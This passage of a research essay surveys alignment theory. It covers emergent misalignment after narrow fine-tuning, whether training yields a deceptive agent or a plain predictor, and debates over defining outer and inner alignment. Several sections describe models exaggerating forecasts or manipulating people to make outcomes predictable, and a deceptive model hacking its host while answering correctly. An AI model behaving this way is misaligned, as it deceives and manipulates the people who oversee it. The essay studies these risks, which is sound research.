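Such features seem to come from pre-training text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and searched a million web documents for text related to the features that controlled misalignment. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. If this is right, pre-training on web text supplies much of the inductive bias for later fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers can select a "malicious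 character" pattern that the model has already learned.

Nadaf's experiment provides evidence that the pattern exists before fine-tuning. Before doing any fine-tuning, he had a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers) read identical answers after two introductions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He used the difference in internal activity to find a small set of directions. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. However, the removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it did not produce a model that gives bad advice in one field and is otherwise unchanged.

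### Why the general solution is easier to reach

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions and, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found the general one much easier to achieve, on measures of efficiency and stability. This would explain why training so often ends at the general solution even though the narrow one exists. For a network that already represents malicious characters, "be malicious" may be a smaller change than "give risky financial advice", although a developer would expect the opposite.

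Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrow solution, but by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under many learning schedules, which vary the size of the training steps over time. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss was also better aligned. A large difference within such a pair would have suggested that some schedules lead to a less harmful solution. The largest difference they found shrank steadily as they added evaluation data. Lower training loss went with more misalignment in most of their other combinations of model and data set, too.

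A failed search of this kind is weaker evidence than a comparison of two known solutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that all their runs may have ended in the same minimum, or in different minima with the same problem. Changing the schedule changes which weights the model passes through during training, but the loss still does not favour the narrow solution.

### Replications

The largest replication casts doubt on how general the effect is. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then tested twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for each. The models completed 240 sentence openings, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as emergently misaligned if fine-tuning on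 insecure code lowered its score significantly more than fine-tuning on secure code did.

Only two of the twelve models met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with one:

| Model | Extra loss of alignment, first seed | Extra loss of alignment, second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
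| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The two consistent models each have more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect grew with size. The three inconsistent models are weaker evidence that the seed matters than they seem. For each one, the two seeds gave results with the same sign, and one result can pass a significance test while another narrowly misses it even when the runs don't really differ. Two seeds per model are too few to tell whether the seed matters.

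Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. By the eighth of about forty steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired at least 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code, but it was no more misaligned than the copy they trained on secure code. By the end of training it was clearly more misaligned. Two copies from the same run can therefore be almost equally good at the task and still behave very differently on other inputs. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that lower loss is linked to more misalignment, because the loss can keep falling after the measured skill has stopped improving.

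There are also reasons to doubt the measurements. The versions of Nadaf's model that he fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those fine-tuned on the educational framing, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports producing emergent misalignment but finding it highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. A handful of good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared after controlling for the length of the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the measured rate can shift substantially when a different judge or threshold is used to score the same answers.

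Narrow training causes broad misalignment in some models, including GPT-4o, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how often. Any measured percentage depends on the questions and the judge as well as the model.

### How stable the default bias is

Much of this evidence also shows networks behaving alike. The hundred copies of BERT gave the same answers to most MNLI pairs, and the CoinRun agents all ran to the right. Models fine-tuned on different data can also behave alike. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers in 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of cases, respectively, on the same 168 prompts, none of which came from those fields.

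Mingard and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation for this kind of agreement in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the common form of gradient descent that computes each step from a small batch of examples. They compared the probability that SGD arrives at a given function with the probability that randomly drawn weights express that function, given that the weights fit the training data. The two were closely correlated, and both favoured simple functions. On this account, SGD behaves roughly as if it were sampling from a Bayesian posterior, and a function has a high prior probability when many settings of the weights express it. The architecture would then determine much of the bias, and the route training takes would matter less.

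Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the term "soft inductive bias" for a preference for simpler functions that does not rule out more complex ones. Such a preference explains how a flexible network can fit random labels and still generalise well from real ones.

A stable bias is useful to developers because they can learn from one trained model how the next is likely to behave, but it doesn't mean that the objective has determined the behaviour. In CoinRun, two goals scored equally well on the objective, and the agents reliably learned the unwanted one. Mingard's and Wilson's accounts are mainly about success on new examples from the training distribution, where the models in McCoy's study agreed anyway. Even with a preference for simplicity, the seed may determine which candidate a network learns when two are almost equally simple, as in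 the three-bit example.

### The case for expecting a plain predictor

If training tends to find simple solutions, networks might be likely to adopt a simple objective. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make this argument in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which asks how people could safely use powerful language models as predictors. They accept that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, it could do anything off-distribution. They therefore need a reason to expect training to produce one kind of model and not another.

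The hope is that training produces a model containing a picture of the world and of a "camera", meaning the process that turns the world into training data. For a language model, the camera includes the way people collect and filter text from the internet. The fear is that training instead produces a deceptive agent, which predicts well during training because doing so serves some other goal.

Almost any long-term goal would give a deceptive agent a reason to predict well until it could safely stop, so a training process that favours simple goals could settle on the simplest of them. If developers are training for something complicated, such as acting on human values, many of these goals are simpler than the intended one. "Predict what the camera shows" is itself simple, so a deceptive agent has less of an advantage over a plain predictor. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that predictive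 models pose the easiest inner alignment problem they know of, and that pre-training a language model is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent.

Experiments, including Goldblum's tests with number sequences, support the general premise that networks are biased towards simple patterns. They give less support to the inference that a model will pursue an objective because the objective is simple. "Get the coin" is a short description of a goal, yet the CoinRun agents learned to go right, which was apparently even easier to learn. Which goal a network learns depends on how easily it can learn that goal from its inputs, and the length of the goal's description in English is a poor guide to that.

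Two plain predictors of what a camera shows could also make the same predictions on all the training text and differ on what the camera would record next year. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether a model that has seen only text from the past will generalise to future dates, and they make it a separate requirement that the model have a fixed, physical conception of its camera.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on flawed code also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. On what Nadaf calls the inference account, the model treats the flawed code as evidence about its author and predicts what that sort of author would say on other subjects, as a plain predictor should. On the rival account, training on one task changes weights that also affect other tasks, and the broad change in behaviour is a by-product. Nadaf found the persona directions in the model before fine-tuning,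 which favours the inference account. But the strongest form of that account also predicts a direction along which the weights can change while barely raising the original loss, and he found none.

If the inference account is right, a model can be a plain predictor and still give malicious answers, because it is predicting a malicious author. This doesn't refute Hubinger and colleagues, who treat the choice of what to predict as a separate problem, but it limits how much safety their simplicity argument can provide.

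A direct test would compare a plain predictor with a deceptive agent that has the same training loss, and measure which one training reaches more easily. The comparison of narrow and general misalignment is the closest analogue, but neither of those solutions has to be a deceptive agent. Training many copies with different seeds would not be enough, since every copy could learn the same hidden goal, as the CoinRun agents did.

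## Whether a wider definition of optimal prediction closes the gap

Equally good predictors can disagree on new inputs because the training loss is computed only on training inputs. One remedy is to widen the definition of optimal prediction so that a model must also do well on the inputs people give it later. Alignment researchers have proposed several versions of this definition, and each requires assumptions about which later inputs count and what the right answers to them are.

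### Unlimited data

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) defines an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" has aims that people would accept. A commenter asked which distribution the infinite data come from. The answer matters because even infinite data from the training distribution would never include a label for 100 in the three-bit example.

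Hubinger answered with the footnote that Finnveden later relied on, which requires optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters. He explained elsewhere that he meant deployment data as well as training data.

Suppose that users of the three-bit model enter 100 once and no other new input, and that the correct label for 100 is 1. Of the sixteen functions that fit the training data, eight also give the right answer on 100, and all eight are optimal by the footnote's definition. They still disagree about 010, 011 and 101. The definition therefore determines every answer the model actually gives, but not what it would have answered on those three inputs.

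Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected that memorising would then be enough, since a model only ever encounters a finite number of inputs. He assumed Hubinger meant all the inputs the model *could* encounter. Hubinger said he didn't, because that requirement is counterfactual, which makes it harder to define, and is stronger than he needed. Another commenter thought Ngo's objection still held, because a table of memorised answers always achieves perfect loss on a finite list, yet hardly seems to be trying to do what people want. If memorising never counts as aligned, then no objective is outer aligned by this definition.

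The answers in a memorised table are all correct, so they do no harm, but the table is a poor model of what developers want. Developers have to choose a predictor before they know what people will ask, so they need one that would correctly answer many questions that may never be asked.

### Identical inputs with different answers

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, raised a different problem in an exchange with Hubinger. "Unlimited data" from training and deployment could be 25 per cent training data or 98 per cent, and the optimal predictor may differ between the two mixtures. If both kinds of data grow without limit while the share from deployment shrinks towards zero, the optimal predictor would be whichever does best on the training distribution.

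Hubinger replied that the mixture matters only in reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, where each example comes with its answer, a model must be correct on every example, however rare, to achieve perfect loss. Wentworth answered that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same label. For example, if a model predicts cancer from MRI scans, each scan has so many pixels that no two in a real data set are likely to match, so the model can be right about all of them. With infinite data, some identical scans would have different labels, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer.

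Suppose a particular scan comes from a patient with cancer in 30 per cent of training cases and 60 per cent of deployment cases. If a share s of the scan's appearances come from deployment, the forecast probability of cancer with the lowest average log loss is 0.3 + 0.3s.

| Share from deployment | Best forecast of cancer | Best yes-or-no answer | Loss in training (bits) | Loss in deployment (bits) |
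|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 | no | 0.88 | 1.25 |
| 2% | 0.306 | no | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 0.450 | no | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.525 | yes | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.600 | yes | 1.15 | 0.97 |

Wentworth's two mixtures are the rows for 2 and 75 per cent. The optimal predictors for these mixtures, in the limit of infinite data, give opposite diagnoses. The best yes-or-no answer changes when two thirds of the scan's appearances come from deployment.

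The example doesn't depend on exact repeats. Wentworth pointed out that real learners cannot represent every function, so they treat many different scans alike, and the same conflict arises between any two scans a learner fails to distinguish.

Hubinger agreed that his definition assumes such conflicts away. He said he intended this, because he wanted a definition of outer alignment that leaves out generalisation. Wentworth thought a definition should be able to separate generalisation problems from other problems when they occur, and that Hubinger's works only in situations without generalisation problems.

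Wentworth's objection is decisive against the phrase "unlimited data", but he also suggested a simple repair, which is to evaluate the predictor on the deployment distribution alone. The best forecast is then 0.6. Another repair is to add the hospital's name to the input, so that a single model can forecast 0.3 in one hospital and 0.6 in another. However, training never included a scan paired with a new hospital's name, so the prediction objective still doesn't settle what the model forecasts for that input.

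### Where the right answers come from

Computing the loss on deployment inputs also requires a correct answer for each input. *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* distinguishes four cases by how these answers are assigned.

| Source of the answer | Example | What "optimal" can mean in use |
|---|---|---|
| A program checks it | Winning a game of chess | Unambiguous |
| Events reveal it | Predicting what a camera will record | Matching what happens, or the best forecast given some stated uncertainty |
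| People supply it on request | Photographs labelled by paid workers | Matching what the labeller would have answered |
| Nobody supplies it, because the data already exist | GPT-3's internet text | Undefined until someone specifies a distribution over all possible text |

Human labellers usually stop when training ends, so after that the definition has to rely on what a labeller would have answered. Finnveden thinks this is manageable, because we can imagine changing only the picture on the labeller's screen and leaving the rest of the world as it is.

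With existing text, we can't vary the input while holding the rest of the world fixed. If the prompt is "Hi I'm Lukas and…", most of GPT-3's task is to work out who is probably writing and what that implies about the rest of the text. In the notation of causal inference, the labelling task concerns p(y | do(x)), the probability of output y if somebody sets the input to x, whereas text prediction concerns p(y | x), the probability of y once we have observed x. Using p(y | do(x)) for GPT-3 would mean guessing what a random person would write on discovering that they had just introduced themselves as Lukas.

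### Three ways to extend a body of text

A definition of optimal text prediction therefore needs a hypothetical process that produces far more text than the internet contains. Finnveden considers three.

One option is to condition a universal prior on the training data and treat the result as the true distribution. The prior could come from a programming language such as Python, or from whatever distribution our universe was drawn from, if that idea makes sense. This gives a definite forecast for every prompt, but the forecast depends on the chosen language, as it did in the three-bit example. Finnveden rejects this option because such priors are probably malign, so almost no objective would count as outer aligned. A commenter objected that he was changing a definition because it made the problem too hard. Finnveden replied that Hubinger's footnote already has this consequence, and that people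 should choose definitions for their usefulness anyway.

Another option is to define the correct continuation of a text as the one humans would predict if they became very good at predicting the training text. This assumes that "humans who became very good" has a definite meaning, but people could improve in different ways and end up disagreeing. Finnveden instead worries about whether the definition would remain useful for systems far better than any human.

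He prefers a definition based on physics. He starts from a moment in the past, such as the formation of the Earth or the creation of the internet, and considers every future that could have followed, with quantum events as the only source of chance. The Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes, assigns each future a probability. He then discards every world that in 2020 did not contain a model with GPT-3's architecture trained on exactly GPT-3's data. Most of the remaining worlds also contain text that the researchers could have used for testing but never did. The optimal predictor is the one that best predicts all this unused text, weighted by the probability of the worlds it appears in.

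GPT-3's training data contain so many details of our world that any world with the same data must closely resemble ours, though small things can vary. Finnveden thinks the definition is mostly well defined and gives sensible results, but he is wary of how contrived it is. He also mentions the awkward case of a prompt that contains the correct factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number published as a challenge to code-breakers. Hardly any world would contain such a text in 2020, so conditioning on it might select some very strange worlds.

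This proposal comes close to closing the gap in theory. Quantum chance gives some probability to almost any prompt, and a predictor with minimal expected log loss must match the true probabilities wherever the input has positive probability. But the definition depends on the date from which the possible futures branch, and the training data don't determine that date. If the futures branch from the birth of the internet, a diary written in 1970 that nobody has yet put online has the same contents in all of them, and an optimal predictor given its title would tend to continue with the real opening line. If they branch from the formation of the Earth, the diary's contents vary.

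Demski thought the physical option would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have, and he considered only the human option feasible. His main objection to the other two was that they would probably predict the world accurately enough to create a new problem, because a prediction can change what happens.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Finnveden concedes that the objective of predicting everything a camera will record may not be outer aligned if people act on the predictions. The model might achieve its lowest loss with predictions that lead people to make the world as predictable as possible, and a world in which everyone is dead is quite predictable. Demski adds that the problem arises even if nobody updates the model after training. If "optimal" means optimal on the inputs the model receives in use, the optimal predictor is by definition the one whose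 influence lowers its loss the most.

Machine-learning researchers call such cases performative prediction. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such a prediction affects what it predicts and may make itself true or false. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) separates two meanings of "best" that coincide when predictions have no influence. A predictor is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we score each predictor on the data that its own use would produce. A predictor is performatively stable if, on the data that its own use produces, no other predictor would have a lower loss.

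Their example is a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Say the chance of heads is 0.6, plus 0.3 times the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5. The penalty for a forecast is its squared error.

| Predictor | Forecast of heads | Resulting chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 0.600 | 0.630 | 0.234 |
| Stable | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.230 |
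| Performatively optimal | 0.750 | 0.675 | 0.225 |

The stable predictor's forecast matches how often heads comes up. The optimal predictor's forecast is too extreme by 7.5 percentage points, but its loss is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The same effect occurs on a much larger scale in Finnveden's camera example.

A different loss function would not remove the problem in general. Log loss and squared error are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that only an honest forecast is optimal when forecasts do not influence the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do influence the outcome, every such rule sometimes makes a dishonest forecast optimal, even though exactly one honest forecast exists. When there are only two possible outcomes, the paper gives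 rules that make the possible dishonesty arbitrarily small.

Defining "optimal" as "stable" would remove the reward for exaggeration, but it may leave several candidates. If everyone trusts a forecaster, a prediction that a bank will fail can cause the withdrawals that ruin it, and a prediction that the bank will survive can keep depositors calm. Either prediction comes true and has zero loss on the data collected after deployment, so that data cannot be used to choose between them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states that a stable predictor's optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which the usual methods for finding a stable predictor arrive at the one with the highest loss on the data it produces.

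Finnveden anticipated such ties. Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be acceptable, so we would have to check every combination of optimal predictions, but we could ignore the learner's inductive bias. That check is enough to judge an objective, but it doesn't tell us whether the forecaster will save the bank or ruin it.

To avoid a counterfactual, Hubinger preferred inputs the model *does* encounter to those it *could* encounter. Influence also undermines this reason. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls performative optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". To say that the forecast of 0.75 is best, we have to consider what the coin would have done under a forecast of 0.643. When predictions affect which inputs arrive, "all the data the model ever encounters" differs between models.

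### Predicting only the word in question

In the comments under his post, Finnveden tried to remove this incentive by narrowing the definition. He imagined researchers reading GPT-3's outputs during a test, and a string of words that would drive them mad and make them hand over control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over all of history, the best model might output that string and then feed itself easy questions. He proposed instead that an optimal model "correctly predicts every word it's asked to predict". A model that wrote the dangerous string would get some of those words wrong.

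For example, suppose that a wrong answer has a loss half a bit higher than the right one but leads to ten easy questions with a loss of 0.1 bits each, while the right answer leads to ten ordinary questions with a loss of 1 bit each. The wrong answer reduces the later loss by 9 bits, so a model that minimised total loss would give it. Under Finnveden's definition, only the half-bit difference on the current answer counts.

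He believed that ordinary supervised training selects for the same thing, because whenever the model gives a wrong answer, gradient descent makes that answer less likely. He was less sure about the reverse case, in which a correct answer leads to ten hard questions. He thought the model would not learn to avoid that answer, though training might never settle.

He also chose to ignore side channels, which are any effects a model has on the world other than through its official output. His definition doesn't constrain them, so a model with a powerful side channel could answer every question correctly and still do harm.

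Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought he agreed about plain gradient descent, but said he wouldn't be surprised if that were totally wrong, because the scenario breaks the usual assumptions of machine learning. He expected the opposite result if developers added an outer loop that adjusts the training settings according to how well the models do.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested almost exactly this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is squared error. If its predictions had no effect on later numbers, the best prediction would be zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one number makes the other perfectly predictable at the next step, so a slightly worse prediction now reduces the loss later.

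Models trained by plain gradient descent almost never took advantage of this. The researchers then kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which trains many models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, and varies their settings. With large populations, the surviving models often gave up present accuracy to make the future easier to predict.

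In a simulated news service, the outer loop made recommendations more accurate but also shifted users' interests faster and further. The researchers moved the models between copies of the environment so that no model would benefit from its own earlier influence. This largely worked in the simple test but failed in the news simulation.

These are toy environments with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, so the results don't show how often large language models meet such opportunities. Still, Finnveden was right about plain gradient descent in this test, and Shah was right that an outer loop can change the outcome. "Correctly predicts every word it's asked to predict" is a coherent definition of optimal, but whether training optimizes for it depends on the whole procedure, including any selection among finished models.

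The narrow definition is reassuring because it is myopic, meaning it gives no weight to later consequences. Shah granted that safe myopic arrangements probably exist, but he also suspected that they would give up many of the benefits people want from advanced AI, and he said he was not confident about this.

### Knowing which predictor is best without being able to find it

Suppose none of these complications arises. Predictions have no influence, every input has one correct label, and the deployment distribution gives equal probability to all eight three-bit inputs. If the true rule is y = x1, the definition allows exactly one optimal predictor, which always assigns probability 1 to the first bit's value.

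A second world could differ only in that the true rule is y = x2. The optimal predictor in that world is equally definite but gives the opposite answer on every unseen input. A learner receives identical training data in both worlds, so it returns the same predictor, which cannot be optimal in both.

A deployment distribution can therefore determine which predictor is best without giving the learner any way to find it. Hubinger could accept this, since he meant his definition for judging objectives and deliberately left out generalisation. Similarly, Finnveden's quantum definition may well single out one predictor, but nobody can sample text from the other possible worlds and train on it.

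*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* requires a model to perform well off-distribution. A reviewer pointed out that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no agent can do this very well unless something constrains the distribution. The reviewer guessed that an agent that meets the requirement must either learn as it goes or recognise unfamiliar inputs and fail gracefully.

Learning during deployment would supply the missing labels, and one labelled example of the input 100 would settle whether y = x1 or y = x2. But the model has to answer that case before it sees the label, and if people act on its answers, those answers may partly determine the labels it later learns from. Unfamiliar inputs are easy to recognise when they have only three bits, but almost every long prompt is new in some respect. A language model needs an inductive bias even to tell which new prompts it can safely answer and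 which call for caution.

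## Whether choosing the inductive bias is outer or inner alignment

No definition of optimal prediction determines what a model should output on new inputs, so developers have to choose an inductive bias or accept whichever one their methods have. If the bias leads to bad results, the failure can be attributed to what the developers asked for (outer alignment) or to how the model turned out (inner alignment). Researchers argued about this on the Alignment Forum in 2020 and 2021, and they still use the two terms in incompatible ways.

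*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) originally applied the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" only to mesa-optimisers. People soon began to talk about inner alignment in models that might contain no search. Hubinger admitted in late 2020 that he had done so too, and that the definitions had become fuzzy as a result.

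### Loss, data and prior as one specification

John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, treats the choice of inductive bias as part of outer alignment. He calls a training set-up outer aligned if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. If a trained model behaves badly in deployment, either it was optimal in training, in which case outer alignment has failed, or the search missed a model that would have done better in training. Inner alignment is therefore about flaws in the search.

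Wentworth illustrates this with evolution. He counts birth control as an outer failure, because selection for reproduction in the ancestral environment is a poor proxy for reproduction in the modern one. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so being willing to use them did not reduce how many children anyone had. His example of an inner failure is "greedy" genes, which increase their own chances of being inherited. They can spread even if they make the organism somewhat less fertile, so they exploit the way evolution searches.

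In a 2021 comment on Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Wentworth also saw no reason to call a mistake in the loss function an outer failure and an equivalent mistake in the data labels something else. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and σ swaps the two labels. If the loss function applies the swap, the penalty on a photograph x with label y is −log₂ q(σ(y)|x). If the loss function is correct but somebody has swapped the labels in the data, each example is (x, σ(y)) and the penalty is the same. Gradient descent therefore produces the same model in both cases.

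Wentworth extends the argument to the prior. Maximum a posteriori inference picks the hypothesis with the smallest sum of total log loss and −log₂ of its prior probability. In the three-bit example, y = x1 had a code of 3 bits and y = x2 a code of 5, and both had zero loss. If a developer adds a 4-bit penalty for y = x1 to the loss, the totals become 7 and 5, and the learner switches to y = x2. Lengthening the code for y = x1 to 7 bits has the same effect. He concludes that a loss function is not aligned or misaligned by itself, and that loss, data and prior together specify what people want.

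The equivalence is exact, but it covers only the result of training, so a developer who finds a cat labelled "dog" still needs to know whether to correct the code or the spreadsheet. Extending the equivalence to the prior also requires an inductive bias that can be written as a penalty, and nobody knows how to write the effect of a random seed or a learning schedule that way.

### Ngo's objection

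In the comments under Wentworth's post, Richard Ngo pointed out that developers can never train a model on everything it will meet, so nearly every failure in deployment would be an outer alignment failure by Wentworth's definition. Ngo added that people had coined "inner alignment" to name a particular kind of generalisation failure, so moving generalisation into outer alignment "basically defeats the point" of having the term.

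The three-bit example supports him. If people want y = x1, fifteen of the sixteen optimal functions are wrong on some unseen input, so the set-up fails Wentworth's test before anyone has trained a model. Wentworth replied that a set-up can pass if its architecture handles the shifts people care about, and cited methods that learn causal structure. A learner that can read only the first bit would pass, but its builder must already have known which bit mattered.

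Ngo described what he took to be the conventional view, in which bad behaviour is an outer alignment problem if the training reward, or a natural generalisation of it, would have rated the behaviour highly. It is an inner alignment problem if the model is a mesa-optimiser that chose the behaviour to further its own goals. Otherwise it is a robustness problem rather than an alignment problem. This view matches ordinary usage better than Wentworth's definition does. But "natural generalisation" assumes that a reward has one obvious extension to new cases, and Goodman's "grue" example gives reason to doubt that.

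In a later update to his post, Wentworth accepted that Ngo and Hubinger were dividing the problem reasonably, though he found their names for the parts misleading. Restating his argument in their terms, he said that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together imply alignment. Because generalisation errors occur with or without a mesa-optimiser, he concluded that mesa-optimisers are a separate problem only to the extent that they exploit an imperfect search.

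### Why Hubinger never blames the objective for deception

Hubinger restricts outer alignment to the objective, which he judges by the models that perform optimally on it in the limit of infinite data. *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* divides the rest of alignment into objective robustness and capability robustness. A model has objective robustness if the goal it appears to pursue remains acceptable by the standard of its training objective, and capability robustness if it pursues that goal competently even on unfamiliar inputs. Inner alignment is objective robustness in a mesa-optimiser. Outer and inner alignment together therefore give a model good aims, but it may still fail through incompetence.

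A deceptive model gains from behaving well in training only if it eventually gives a bad answer. Hubinger's limit includes the data on which it does so, so the model isn't optimal and the objective isn't at fault. By his definition, deception is always a failure of objective robustness, and also of inner alignment if the model is a mesa-optimiser. Wentworth calls the same model an outer alignment failure if it ties for the best score in training, because the training set-up gave a deceptive model full marks. They agree about what the model does and disagree only about which data should count in judging whether it is optimal.

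One commenter tried to construct a deceptive model that never gives a wrong answer. On some input, its computation hacks the machine it runs on, while the official output remains correct. Hubinger answered that one can define the model's output to include such effects. That keeps the definition intact, but the objective then covers everything the model does to the world, which is much more than log loss on the next token covers.

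In his newsletter's opinion on *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Rohin Shah doubted that capability robustness and objective robustness can be cleanly separated. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity. The CoinRun agents that dodged every obstacle and then ran past the coin could be described as skilled agents with the wrong goal, or as agents that were bad at finding coins. The first description seems more natural because running to the end of the level is a coherent goal.

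### Shah's split between training and deployment

Shah proposed separating outer from inner alignment by distribution. Outer alignment means that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned model behaves well on the deployment distribution. In a second version, outer alignment means that the model behaves well in training, which shows that it is useful, and inner alignment means that it does not cause a catastrophe in deployment, which shows that it is safe.

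One advantage is that developers can check outer alignment by watching the model during training. Shah objected that under Hubinger's limit of infinite data, anyone defending an objective must argue about every situation that could arise. He preferred to keep such demands within inner alignment.

Dropping the limit and leaving the rest of Hubinger's scheme unchanged doesn't work either. In Shah's example, an agent in a grid world never encounters lava during training, but the reward function happens to give 100 points for walking into it. If outer alignment covered only the training distribution, and inner alignment required only that the agent follow the reward function, then the reward function would count as outer aligned and an agent that walked into lava at the first opportunity would count as inner aligned. Shah avoids this result because his criterion for inner alignment requires good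 behaviour, regardless of what the reward function would reward.

Under Shah's division, the inductive bias belongs to inner alignment because it determines how a model extends its training to new inputs. But inner alignment then no longer has any special connection with optimisers. Ngo objected to a similarly broad definition that Hubinger had suggested, because it would count every failure of competence as a failure of alignment.

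Shah also agreed with Finnveden that malign priors are an inner problem. He argued that Solomonoff induction is a process of learning, whereas outer alignment, as Hubinger defines it, concerns the loss at the optimum. With unlimited data, the malign hypotheses would lose their influence whichever programming language defined the prior, so the danger is that they take over after a finite amount of data. Hubinger had at first classed this danger as an outer problem. A commenter who accepted Finnveden's classification said it was no evidence against malign priors also being an outer problem.

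### Optimising under uncertainty

Demski traced the disagreement to two ideas of optimisation. In the first, the optimiser has everything it needs to score each candidate and only has to find the one with the highest score. Wentworth's division suits this case because a bad result must come from either the scoring or the search. In the second, which Demski calls optimisation under uncertainty, some of the information needed for scoring is missing. A learner that will face new inputs is in this position and has to fill the gap somehow.

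Early stopping is his clearest example. Developers often halt gradient descent before the training loss reaches its minimum, typically when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. In the barometer example, suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and gradient descent moves it towards 0.75, which best fits the four training days, three of them wet. A developer who stops at 0.6, the true chance of rain, gets a training loss of 0.88 bits instead of 0.81, but an expected loss on new days of 0.97 bits instead of 1.05. If the training loss defined the task, stopping early would just be a failure of search. Developers do it because the way they reached a candidate can give them a reason to trust it beyond its training loss.

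A prior can produce the same forecast. If the prior acts like six earlier days added to the record, three wet and three dry, then six of the ten days are wet and the best fit is 0.6. Someone who sees only the forecast cannot tell whether a prior or an early stop produced it. This is why Demski treats the prior and the search as one thing, the inductive bias. He grants that supplying a prior can always turn the problem into ordinary optimisation, but says this is usually so impractical that machine-learning researchers often don't consider what their prior might be. They would also need an imperfect search to approximate the result.

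Some methods use no prior. Demski mentions online convex optimisation, in which a learner repeatedly makes a choice and then sees the resulting loss. Researchers judge the learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice in hindsight. They can prove bounds on regret without assigning probabilities to the losses.

If this is right, Wentworth's two categories don't cover the usual case in machine learning. The inductive bias fills in what the specification left out, so it is neither part of a finished specification nor a defect in the search.

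Demski's comments on Finnveden's post show how broadly inner alignment can be defined. If the true target is the loss on the data a model will actually meet, none of the difficulty belongs to outer alignment. Prediction then "is the whole inner alignment problem", Demski says, because someone who could predict well enough could also foresee which models would turn treacherous and penalise them during training.

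On the other reading, the target is inference with a particular prior, and the difficulty becomes part of outer alignment. Such a target is acceptable only if the prior doesn't favour malign hypotheses, so showing that it is outer aligned requires dealing with the agents that inner alignment was supposed to cover.

### Dr Nefarious

Wentworth tested these categories on an imaginary villain, Dr Nefarious, who lives in the same world as a predictive model and knows that people will ask it what he is going to do. He might resolve to attack a city unless its government pays him, because he expects the model to predict this correctly and the government to pay. He never sends a threat, because the government learns his plan from the model's prediction. Wentworth calls this acausal manipulation.

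The model's answer is useful as a prediction only if it depends on what Dr Nefarious would really do, but then he can influence people through it. People could avoid this problem by not asking, but they may need to know what he plans so they can defend themselves.

Wentworth argues that this is an outer alignment failure, although it looks like an inner one because the model represents a hostile agent. Nobody can specify what a good model should do in this case. If people could, they could put it in the objective, and any remaining failure would come from the search.

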